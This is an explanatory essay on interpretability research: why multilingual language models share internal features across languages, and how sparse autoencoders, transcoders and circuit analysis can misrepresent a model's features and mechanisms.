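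Another of their experiments suggests that a shortage of parameters isn't enough to make languages share machinery, and that training must also be able to find what the languages have in common. They reversed the word order of every Fake-English sentence and trained the small network again. It had as few parameters as before, and sharing would have helped it just as much. It predicted missing words about as well, but its score fell to 0.01. Giving each language a different half of the text, so that no sentence appeared in both, cut the score to 0.25.

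### More parameters, more layers

In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) varied model size more systematically. They trained BERT models on Russian and their own version of Fake-English, then fine-tuned them in Fake-English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing is right a third of the time. The smaller the gap between a model's accuracy in Fake-English and in Russian, the better the skill transfers to Russian. All the models below have 12 layers.

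| Parameters (millions) | Fake-English | Russian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 65.5% | 46.6% | 18.9 |
| 11.8 | 71.3% | 56.3% | 15.0 |
| 29.7 | 76.6% | 61.4% | 15.2 |
| 132.8 | 79.0% | 65.7% | 13.3 |
| 283.1 | 79.6% | 65.4% | 14.2 |

The smallest model transferred worst between languages, and above about 12 million parameters, size made little difference. If scarce parameters caused languages to share machinery, the smallest model should have transferred best. But these results measure performance, and a weak model could have shared features without being able to use them well.

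However, all of these models may have been too small to store their training text. At about one bit per character, the text (roughly a gigabyte per language) contains some 1.5 billion bits of information. The largest model could store only about a billion, even at 3.6 bits per parameter. So the experiment did not include oversized models, which Dufter and Schütze tested, and both results could be right if sharing increases with model size up to a point and then decreases.

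Depth mattered more. K and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the total between 133 and 139 million parameters. The gap fell from 21.6 points with one layer to 11.3 with 24. Bits per parameter hardly depend on depth, so the models had about the same storage capacity, but transfer improved with depth. A plausible reason is that a shared store needs layers before it to translate words into concepts and layers after it to translate them back.

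Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT*, suggested that the relation between capacity and sharing "may not be monotonic". They trained BERT and two older, much smaller methods, GloVe and Word2Vec, on 15 languages. The older methods give each word a single fixed vector. They matched words across languages better than BERT when trained on 200,000 sentences per language, but BERT did much better with a million.

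This compares different kinds of model, so it can't show where a peak in size would be, but it's more informative about data. With more data, BERT's sharing improved greatly while its size stayed the same. Most of that improvement disappeared when Liu and colleagues cut its input to 20 tokens at a time. They think BERT aligns languages partly through which words occur together over long stretches of text, which takes a lot of data and capacity to learn.

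### From Spanish neurons to English earthquakes

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, tracked how languages came to share machinery during training. They expected models to memorise each language separately until space ran out, then merge what they had stored. They examined copies, saved during training, of two openly released BLOOM models with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters. They also trained a third model, with about 257 million parameters, on 16 languages so that they could save copies more often.

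For the smaller BLOOM model they chose 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", and used 100 of these for the other two models. They collected English sentences with and without each concept and translated them all by machine. For each language, they scored every neuron on how well its activity separated the two groups of sentences. If the same neurons score highly for "earthquake" in Spanish and in Hindi, the two lists of scores are strongly correlated.

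The correlations were weak at step 1,000 and much stronger by step 400,000, though nearly all of the rise came before step 100,000. About a sixth of the 500 best neurons for a concept in one language, or some 83 neurons, were also among the best 500 in another. Chance alone would give two or three, since a model of this shape has around 98,000 neurons in these blocks. The overlap grew mainly in the middle layers, where it also became harder to identify the input language from the activations.

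Overlapping neurons may do different jobs in each language, so Riemenschneider and Frank also tested how they affect what the smaller BLOOM model writes. They took the 500 best neurons for a concept in Spanish text, held them at their typical values for that concept, and had the model write from an empty prompt. The model wrote mostly in Spanish at training step 10,000 but mostly in English at step 400,000, for instance about earthquakes in Japan. Apparently, the neurons had come to represent the concept without the language, so the model defaulted to its strongest language.

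The test is causal, so it is stronger evidence than the correlations. But the counts cover only the language of the output, and the only evidence that the texts stayed on topic is a handful of examples. One of those, from "earthquake" neurons found in Chinese text, is mostly about something else. Neurons found in Swahili text didn't produce much Swahili at any stage.

None of this isolates capacity as the cause. Between step 1,000 and step 400,000 the model sees more text, gets better at every language and fills up, all at the same time. The larger BLOOM model went through the same change with more than twelve times as many parameters. In the 257-million-parameter model, related languages had begun to align by step 512, when it had read only 16,384 passages. It can hardly have been full by then. (Related languages share many word fragments, which could explain some of that early alignment.)

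### Sharing rises with scale

Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). This is the finding that is hardest to reconcile with scarcity. The researchers gave the models paragraphs along with French and Chinese translations. Of the features active on either version of a paragraph, they counted how many were active on both.

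They also traced how Claude gives the opposite of "small" in different languages. In each language, the same features for smallness and for opposites became active and led to features for largeness, which the model then turned into a word in that language. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable opposite of "hot" in the other languages too. This is good evidence of a shared subroutine, since the same operation works on different words in several languages.

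The comparison between model sizes is weaker evidence. It involves two models, Anthropic doesn't give the size of the smaller one, and their training may also differ. Each model's features come from a separately trained dictionary, which could account for part of the difference. Still, tests of behaviour show a trend in the same direction. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well knowledge learned in one language carries over to others, found better transfer in larger models of every family tested, though the gains shrank at the largest sizes.

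Sharing might also have depended on English, which dominates most training data. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training 12-layer models of about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20% to 90% of the text, and the rest was split equally among the other four languages. They also trained a model without any English.

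They extracted features with transcoders, which are sparse replacements for a network's layers, trained to reproduce each layer's output from its input. If *p*ₗ is the share of a feature's activity that falls in language *l*, its multilingual score is

*H* = −Σₗ *p*ₗ log *p*ₗ / log 5

A feature that is equally active in all five languages scores 1, one split evenly between two languages scores 0.43, and one confined to a single language scores 0. In every mixture, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The model without English had the same pattern, so sharing doesn't require a dominant language to translate into.

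Producing output in a particular language seems to take little machinery specific to that language. In the last layers, each language had a few features that were active on half to all of its tokens. Swapping one language's set for another's made words of the new language much more likely, although getting the right word usually took further changes. Reading a language in can take more machinery. The tokenizer broke Arabic words into small fragments, and much of the work in the first few layers was putting them back together.

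Harrasse and colleagues call the shared middle a property of the architecture. Their training mixtures rule out English dominance as the cause, but the team didn't vary model size on its own. A second set of models lacked the pattern, but these were smaller (about 69 million parameters), shallower (four layers) and trained on simple children's stories. Given K and colleagues' results, the lack of depth is a likely reason.

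### Competing explanations

Scarcity explains Dufter and Schütze's comparison of sizes but little else. Their large network shared machinery even though it wasn't short of parameters, their small one failed to share when the word order was reversed, and transfer usually improves with scale. But large language models train on far more text than they can store, so a bigger model isn't necessarily under less pressure. The results on scale therefore count against the idea that more pressure produces more sharing, but they don't show what a model with spare capacity would do.

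Some of what looks like sharing can arise even when it saves no parameters. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that were each trained on a single language and had no parameters in common. The models arranged translations of the same sentences in similar patterns, and the similarity grew steadily as the training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Languages describe the same world, so models of them become similar even when trained separately. A multilingual model then only has to line the patterns up, which is presumably much easier than developing a common code from scratch, though something in training must still favor this.

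The late rise in sharing and the effect of extra data both suggest that more training helps. But K and colleagues trained models of different sizes for the same standard length, and the smallest still transferred worst, so training time alone isn't enough.

Another possibility is that larger models are better at finding the shared solution. Small ones might get stuck memorising each language separately, as Johnston and colleagues' small models did with two-hop answers. If so, changing how a model trains should increase sharing even when its size stays the same. This happened when Dufter and Schütze replaced some of the masked words with similar words from another language. On real text, the replacements raised their model's accuracy from 57% to 61% in German and from 45% to 54% in Hindi, with fine-tuning only in English.

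*Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) reports a similar effect. A model trained with an extra objective of matching words to their translations gave more consistent answers across languages than a similar model without it. The researchers suspected that superposition had entangled features for grammar with features for facts. Their comparison shows that the objective helps, but it doesn't confirm that the features were entangled.

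Neither longer training nor easier optimisation explains why sharing lowers the error. If the reason isn't the saving in space, it is most likely that a shared store can pool evidence. If a fact appears ten times in each of ten languages, separate stores get ten exposures each, while a shared store gets a hundred. Allen-Zhu and Li found that extra exposures matter a great deal. Pooling would help even in a model with unlimited room, and a larger model has more capacity for the concepts and translation stages that pooling requires.

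Pooling would also explain why sharing disappeared so easily in Dufter and Schütze's large network. Both languages contained the same sentences, and the network trained on them a hundred times, so neither language provided information that the other lacked. But giving each language different sentences should then have increased sharing, and in their small network it decreased. Perhaps the matching sentences had made the languages easier to align, and with so little text this mattered more than the benefit of pooling.

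On balance, evidence pooled across languages and enough training to find their common structure explain more of these results than a shortage of parameters does. Scarcity may well contribute, but no one has measured how much.

### Separating the causes

A decisive experiment would use invented facts, as Allen-Zhu and Li did, and write them in ten artificial languages. With the quantities in the first table, a shared store takes 27.8 million bits and separate stores take 200 million. At 2 bits per parameter, the shared store needs about 14 million parameters and the separate stores need about 100 million. A researcher could train one model of 30 million parameters, which has room only for the shared store, and another of 300 million, which also has room for the separate stores. Both models would need the same depth, a learning rate tuned for their size, and training until the error stops falling.

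Withholding some facts from some languages would show whether a model can use in one language what it learned in another. To test whether the model stores only one copy of a fact, researchers could change the stored fact in one language and check whether it also changes in the other nine.

| Cause of sharing | 30 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Shares | Keeps separate stores |
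| Pooled evidence | Shares | Shares when each fact is rare in each language, and less when it is common |

If training length explains the difference, sharing would appear later in one model than in the other but reach the same level. If optimisation is the obstacle, the 30-million-parameter model might fail to share machinery when trained from scratch but succeed when made by shrinking the larger model after training. Adding languages while keeping exposures per language fixed would be less useful, because it increases both the pressure on storage and the evidence available for pooling.

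## What would each route look like in a dictionary of features?

Anthropic's count of features shared between languages depends on both the model and how researchers built the dictionaries the features came from.

### Training a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of mostly zeros, and a decoder, which rebuilds *x* from that list. Each entry in the list is the activity of one latent. Apart from some details, the design in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) is

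*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *c*ᵢ)

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₖ*d*ₖ

The weights *e*ᵢ and the constant *c*ᵢ determine when latent *i* is active. The direction *d*ᵢ, which has length one, is what the latent adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises the average of

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₖ)

The squared term penalises reconstruction errors, and the other term, the sparsity penalty, penalises latent activity. The researcher sets λ, and a higher value gives fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction. Some later designs limit the number of active latents directly. TopK, for example, keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input.

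The researcher also chooses the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. The team periodically reset latents that had stopped activating during training, so that they would cover inputs the dictionary rebuilt badly. They kept the encoder simple because a more powerful method might recover features that the network cannot access.

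A transcoder has the same form, but it is trained to predict the layer's output instead of reconstructing the layer's input, so its latents represent steps of the computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders for models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found transcoder latents significantly more interpretable than those of sparse autoencoders.

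This change of target also allows a new kind of mistake, which Olah (2025) describes in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. If a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations from interpretable latents, it validly describes what those activations contain. But a transcoder with interpretable latents can reproduce a layer's outputs by a method the layer doesn't use.

### The signs to look for

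If a layer uses superposition, a good dictionary should recover more features than the layer has dimensions. The features' directions should overlap, and unrelated features, such as "tax law" and "dog", should interfere with each other.

A shared subroutine should appear as one latent or a small group of latents, active in many contexts and with similar effects on later layers in each. A lookup table should appear as many latents that are each active in only a narrow range of contexts and have their own output. A network that uses both superposition and shared subroutines should show signs of both, since a broadly active latent's direction can overlap with those of other latents.

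A dictionary's training can also produce or hide these signs. Suppose a model represents the coloured shapes from Thorpe's codes, but with ten colours and ten shapes. It gives each colour and each shape its own direction, all of length one and at right angles, so a red square has the activations *v*_red + *v*_square. The dictionary could have one latent for each colour and one for each shape, or one for each of the 100 pairs. The latent for red squares would have the direction (*v*_red + *v*_square)/√2, which also has length one.

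| | 20 separate latents | 100 pair latents |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents per object | 2 | 1 |
| Activity of each active latent | 1 | 1.41 |
| Sparsity penalty per object | 2λ | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries rebuild every object perfectly, but the pair latents have the lower penalty. With room for 100 latents, training therefore favours one latent per object, even though the model composes the objects from 20 features. With room for 60, the dictionary could keep the 20 separate latents and add 40 pairs. If all objects are equally common, that lowers the average number of active latents from 2 to 1.6. The researcher would find more "features" by enlarging the dictionary, even though the model had not changed.

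### Do trained dictionaries really learn pairs?

Demian Till made the general argument in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, and Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. They trained a network with two dimensions on inputs that combined one of two "colours" with one of two "shapes", then fitted sparse autoencoders to its activations. Most of the latents represented colour-shape pairs, and changing the learning rate or the sparsity penalty didn't reliably help.

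Part of this result is weaker than it looks because, in one dataset, the two features on an input always had the same strength, so the only inputs were four fixed pairs. In the comments on *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, one of the researchers conceded that the true features of that dataset weren't the ones the team had claimed. In a better test, inputs showed only one colour or shape 75% of the time. More of the autoencoders then found the separate features, but some still learned pairs.

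Two colours and two shapes are also an unusually favourable case for pairs, because the four pairs need no more latents than the four separate features. With ten of each, the 100 pairs need five times as many latents as the 20 separate features, and each pair occurs on 1% of inputs while each colour occurs on 10%. Anders and colleagues expect dictionaries to recover the separate features as the number of colours and shapes grows, though they didn't test this. A dictionary with one latent for each of the 100 pairs is therefore possible and has the lower penalty, but training might not reach it. Pair latents seem most likely for combinations that occur often, in dictionaries with latents to spare.

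### Splitting in larger dictionaries

Language models offer many examples of feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary it split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examines splitting systematically, using eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. The team added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent had supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, which was now being added to the reconstruction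 twice, so the team replaced the smaller dictionary's version with the new latent.

Many latents in the larger dictionaries added new information, and many others replaced old versions. As the dictionary grew in steps from 768 to 12,288 latents, adding the first kind increased the number of active latents per input. Swapping in the second kind reduced it on average, as the sparsity penalty would favour. Some replacements closely resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary can therefore find features that a smaller one missed while also merging features that the smaller one had separated.

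The directions of the latents can help show whether a set of pairs hides a composition. In the example with ten colours and ten shapes, "red square" minus "red circle" equals "blue square" minus "blue circle", and all 100 pair directions fit into 19 dimensions. If the model had given each pair its own arbitrary direction, these differences would not match, and the directions could span up to 100 dimensions.

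Leask and colleagues looked for such regularities by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It rebuilt the direction for "Einstein" from directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others, and many of these components resembled latents in smaller dictionaries. So the representation of Einstein reuses features that also apply to other people. But those three components would fit Max Planck equally well, so the model needs something else to distinguish them. Even a fully compositional direction wouldn't show how the model retrieves Einstein's birthplace, which it may well look up as a separate fact.

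### When a general latent has exceptions

Absorption makes a general feature look narrower than it is. Suppose a model has a feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". If each feature had its own latent, both latents would be active on "short". The dictionary can instead use one latent for all S-words except "short", and another that adds both features when "short" appears. The reconstruction is equally good, and only one latent is active for each S-word. Unlike the 100 pairs, this arrangement takes no extra latents, so a small dictionary can use it too.

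*A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) studies first letters and argues that when features form a hierarchy like this one, a sparse autoencoder will fail to recover them even if each feature is a sparsely active direction. The resulting latents fail to activate in seemingly arbitrary cases. No dictionary tested in the paper identified the letter as well as a linear probe trained to do so, and tuning the dictionaries helped only partly.

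*Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same tests and explains how they work. A linear probe finds the direction for a first letter, and a second probe, restricted to a few latents, picks the latents that detect the letter best. Absorption is the rate at which these latents miss words that start with the letter. To measure splitting, the researchers give the restricted probe another latent and check how much its F1 score rises. This score combines the share of the letter's words that the probe finds with the share of its detections that are correct (1 is perfect). The researchers count an increase of more than 0.03 as a split, and they treat a latent as representing a letter only if its score exceeds 0.4.

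A split latent is thus good evidence that the activations contain the distinction, since otherwise the dictionary couldn't make it, but weak evidence that the model has a separate mechanism for each case. The model's own S feature could be just as active on "short" as on any other S-word, with the same effects on later layers, even if the dictionary's "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short". Someone who looked only at the latent might then wrongly conclude that the model handles "short" separately.

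### Latents that are active almost everywhere

Some latents are broadly active, firing on 10% to 50% of tokens, and these might seem to be the clearest sign of a shared subroutine. Researchers have often suspected that they are by-products of training the dictionary, but *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to think that they reflect the model. Sun and colleagues removed the directions of these latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and trained a new dictionary on what remained. The new dictionary had far fewer broadly active latents, which didn't happen when they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparser latents.

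Many of the broadly active latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activity can't be negative, so the dictionary uses two latents to describe one line that the model uses in both directions. Here too, there are more latents than things they describe.

Some of these latents carry information that is useful in almost any text, such as how far the current word is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others affect how certain the model is about the next token. Removing one such latent's direction substantially changed the spread of the model's predictions. Most of that change disappeared when the researchers held fixed the step that rescales the activations before the output, which suggests that the model uses the direction to adjust its confidence through that step. This is close to what we would expect from a shared subroutine, because the same signal appears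 to have the same effect in very different texts.

Consistent effects are less informative near the output. A latent in the last layer always adds the same direction just before the output, so it almost inevitably affects the same tokens every time. For example, one last-layer latent is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Similar effects in different contexts are better evidence in earlier layers, because later layers could have processed the signal differently.

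Sun and colleagues also found latents in the middle layers whose apparent meaning changed with the text. In one passage, a pair of latents seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another the same pair seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference. The researchers strengthened one latent or the other, let the model continue the passage, and had a language model judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the eleven pairs that responded best, 2% to 5% of the judgements were unclear when the examples came from the same passage, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other passages.

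These latents therefore have different effects in different contexts, which seems to count against a shared subroutine. But they might mark which of two current topics is active, and later layers could use that marker in the same way whatever the topics are. Sun and colleagues consider something like this possible but don't claim to have shown it. A broadly active latent is evidence that the model carries some signal in many contexts. To show that the model performs one operation on that signal, researchers have to find out what later layers do with it.

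Counting the latents active in both of two contexts raises a similar problem, because some may be active for irrelevant reasons. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) checked this for English and French. A paragraph and its translation shared more active latents in their last sentences than in their first, while unrelated paragraphs shared fewer, so irrelevant activity probably doesn't explain the overlap.

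### A table entry that the model lacks

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can replace a general algorithm with a lookup table. The network it has to imitate takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It uses two neurons per number:

|*x*ᵢ| = ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + ReLU(−*x*ᵢ)

Trained on random inputs, the transcoder found almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra latent that adds

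*p* · ReLU(λ*p* · *x* − *b*)

to the output, where λ and *b* are now learned constants. This latent recognises *p* and outputs the whole answer at once. The general method needs three active latents for *p* and the special latent does it with one, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The latents for the first three numbers also shifted so that they were silent on *p*. Such latents form only if an input repeats and the training rewards sparsity, and what mattered was the product of the two.

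The difference shows when the input changes slightly. With λ = 1, *b* = 2 and no other latent responding, the input (1, 1, 1) gives the correct output of 1 for each number. If the first number rises to 1.1, all three outputs rise to 1.1, while in the original network only the first would change.

Text is full of repeated phrases, so a transcoder for a language model has many chances to make this mistake. But language models also memorise phrases, and a latent for a whole memorised phrase would be accurate. Comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the network's can distinguish the two cases. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output responds to a small change in each input. Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, which removed the special latent and left some of the others slightly rotated.

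Superposition complicates this remedy. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the network's Jacobian contains one strong response for the active feature and, on Olah's account, nine weak ones for the others. A transcoder that matched this Jacobian perfectly would also reproduce the interference. Olah presents the experiment as preliminary and asks readers to give it little confidence, but the toy network is simple enough that the special latent is certainly a wrong description of it.

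Cross-layer transcoders, which Harrasse and colleagues used on multilingual models, can also hide a chain of steps, because a latent in one layer can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model of yes-or-no logic whose mechanism is known. The transcoder could rewrite a circuit with several hops as a sum of single-hop circuits. If this also happens in language models, a model that first finds Bob's mother and then her boss might appear to look up the boss directly.

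### Replacing latents with transforms

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic report a similar distortion in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. When they used transcoders to study addition in a language model, the transcoders broke the operation into latents for individual sums, such as one for a 6 and a 9 giving a last digit of 5. Other research suggests that transformers arrange numbers geometrically, so that simple transformations can do arithmetic on them. The latents describe the results accurately but miss that structure.

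Lindsey and colleagues propose replacing the latents with matrices. Their method, called MOLT, computes

output = Σₜ φ(*e*ₜ · *x* − *b*ₜ) · *U*ₜ*V*ₜ*x*

The function φ switches a transform on when the input meets its condition, and the transform then applies the matrix *U*ₜ*V*ₜ to the whole input. This is much closer to a shared subroutine than a transcoder latent is, since a latent can only add one fixed direction at varying strength. The transform's output depends on the rest of the input, so one transform might handle many different sums.

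A transform also takes more storage than a transcoder latent. Each matrix has a limited rank, the number of independent directions it can read and write, and a transform of rank 32 has about as many weights as 32 latents. Lindsey and colleagues used ranks from 32 to 512, so transforms are worthwhile only if each one replaces many latents.

In the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs reproduced the layer's output better than transcoders with the same number of active parts and 1,024 times as much training computation. The largest transcoders had about 10 million latents. In a separate 18-layer model, the MOLTs also matched the layer's Jacobian better than the transcoders did, and the transcoders' match got worse as they grew. Part of this advantage is built in, because a transcoder with 50 active latents can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, while a single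 transform can respond to hundreds.

If transcoders become less faithful as they grow, adding latents may make the table more detailed without bringing the description closer to the model's mechanism. But a MOLT's better fit doesn't prove that its transforms are the model's own subroutines. Some transforms were active under understandable conditions, such as Spanish text, but Lindsey and colleagues, who call the work preliminary, often couldn't tell what a transform contributed. A "France" transform that mapped a "France" feature to "Paris" seemed redundant. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) developed a closely related method that divides a layer into tens of thousands of specialised sublayers. Their reason was also that sparse latents reproduced the original layer too inaccurately.

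### How much would a random dictionary find?

A dictionary may also score well without having found the model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. Each dictionary had 3,200 latents and matching sparsity.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs captured about 67% of the variation in the activations, but one of them, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs captured about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost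 all of them among the most common.

In real models nobody knows the right features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with partly random ones. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for a 2,304-dimensional layer of Gemma 2 2B. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These dictionaries did almost as well as normal ones. They captured 79% of the variation, compared with 85%, and scored 0.88, compared with 0.90, on a test of whether a language model could predict a latent's activity from a short description. They did at least as well at editing a single fact, such as the country Paris is in, without disturbing others.

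This control is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6. That leaves a lot of room for learning, since two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02.

The trained dictionaries had a clear advantage over dictionaries with completely fixed directions, which are a stricter control. The fixed ones captured 58% of the variation and scored about 0.6 on editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained ones. The two did equally well when Korznikov and colleagues picked the single best latent for detecting a concept, such as the topic of a news story. Among 73,728 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test transcoders, and they present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not of sparse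 autoencoders themselves.

Randomising the model instead of the dictionary gives a similar reason for caution. Such scores don't show whether the model behind the latents has learned anything, as the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states.

This dictionary would contain overlapping latents even if the model had no superposition, because 73,728 directions can't all be at right angles in 2,304 dimensions. Low average interference also proves little, since random directions have it too. The excess interference that Borobia and colleagues found in published dictionaries is more informative. It varied with layer depth but not with the number of latents, so it isn't simply a result of the dictionary size the researchers chose. But it measures how unevenly the latents share the available dimensions, not how many features the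 model has.

The number of latents is therefore poor evidence for superposition on its own, even when it far exceeds the number of dimensions. The case would be stronger if the same latents kept appearing in separately trained dictionaries, and if those with distinct effects on the model's behaviour outnumbered the layer's dimensions.

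## What would each route look like in circuits and weights?

Two tasks may depend on the same part of a model only because they share space there, so this overlap doesn't show that the model solves both in the same way.

Most of the evidence concerns attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a head as two circuits. Its query and key matrices determine how much the current token attends to each earlier one. Its value and output matrices determine what the head copies from those tokens and in which directions it adds the result to the current token's activations. A head in GPT-2 works with 64 dimensions, so it has room for more than one mechanism. If removing a head worsens performance on both a task about names and a task about colours, the head may perform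 a single operation that both tasks need, or it may hold a separate operation for each task in overlapping directions.

### Four tests

Removing the whole head can't settle the matter, but more selective tests can.

| Test | One shared operation | Two operations in overlapping directions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole head | Both tasks fail | Both tasks fail |
| Remove only the direction that the name task uses | Both tasks fail | Names fail, colours barely change |
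| Move the head's input from a name prompt into a colour prompt | Later layers use the transplanted signal | Only interference gets through |
| Try an unseen task of the same kind | The head can help immediately | The head has no operation for it |

Suppose the head multiplies its input by a matrix *W*. If there is one shared operation,

*W* = *uv*ᵀ

which takes the inner product of the input with *v* and writes the result in direction *u*. Both tasks put their signal along *v* and read the result along *u*. If there are two operations,

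*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ

and the name task uses the first pair of directions while the colour task uses the second. Let every direction have length one, let *v*₁ and *v*₂ have an inner product of 0.1, and let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be at right angles.

If we remove the name task's direction from the head's input on a colour prompt with a signal of 1, a single shared operation outputs nothing, while with two separate operations the output along *u*₂ only drops to 1 − 0.1², or 0.99. If we instead replace the input with one from a name prompt, the colour task receives a signal of 1 from the shared operation but only 0.1 from the separate ones. A new task, say about countries, can use the shared operation if earlier layers write along *v* and later ones read along *u*. With separate operations, training would have to add a third pair of directions unless the task fit an existing pair.

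The example also shows why it's hard to read circuits straight from the weights. The connection from *v*₁ to *u*₂ has a strength of 0.1, although neither task uses it. Shi and colleagues describe evidence of the same problem in a one-layer language model. For one feature, circuit connections and those produced by interference overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. This finding was reported with low confidence.

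For some operations, the two routes are harder to tell apart. A head that copies whatever it attends to must carry "Matthew" and "blue" in different directions, because later layers have to distinguish them. Removing the "Matthew" direction would therefore leave the head able to copy colours, even if it copied every word by the same rule. A better test is to remove the signal that determines where the head attends, or to try a word that the model has rarely had to copy.

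### Names and coloured objects

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, a text mentions Matthew and Robert and then continues "Robert gave a ring to", and the model should predict "Matthew". In the second, the prompt starts with an answered question about other objects, to show the model that it should reply with a colour. It then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil.

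The researchers traced each circuit with path patching. For the name task, they ran the model on two prompts that differed only in which name was repeated, and saved all the activations. They then put one head's output from the first run into the second, and let the change reach only a chosen target, such as the final prediction. If the prediction moved towards the other name, the head affected it directly. They made the heads with the largest direct effects the new targets, and worked backwards through the model.

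In the name task, some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Inhibition heads use this to steer later heads, called mover heads, away from "Robert", so they attend to the remaining name and copy it into the prediction. In the colour task, the model has to look for the repeated word, "pencil", rather than ignore it. Content gatherer heads pass on which object the question is about, and mover heads copy its colour. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what random guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads from the same layers had no effect.

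The two circuits shared 25 of the 32 heads that belonged to either, or 78%. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two randomly chosen sets of the same sizes would share about two. Merullo and colleagues also point to a circuit for comparing numbers in GPT-2 Small that has essentially nothing in common with the name circuit, so such overlap isn't inevitable.

GPT-2 Medium always chose one of the three listed colours, but the right one only 49.6% of the time. The three inhibition heads were active but attended to all the colours, including the correct one. Another head from the name circuit, which lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, was barely active. Merullo and colleagues forced these four heads to split their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

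The improvement in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers specified which colours were wrong. The fourth head alone raised accuracy to 78.1% by making those colours less likely. The effect of the three inhibition heads on the mover heads is better evidence. After the change, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the correct prediction roughly tripled. This is close to a successful transplant test, because an "ignore this" signal had the same effect on later heads whether it referred to a name or a colour.

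This supports a shared link between the inhibition heads and the mover heads, but it doesn't show that the inhibition heads choose their targets the same way in both tasks. In the name task they rely on repetition, whereas in the colour task they attended to colours that occurred only once. The model also had a useful mechanism that went unused, and Merullo and colleagues suspect this is because information about the question arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13, so this may be another case of the one-way limit that makes two-hop questions difficult.

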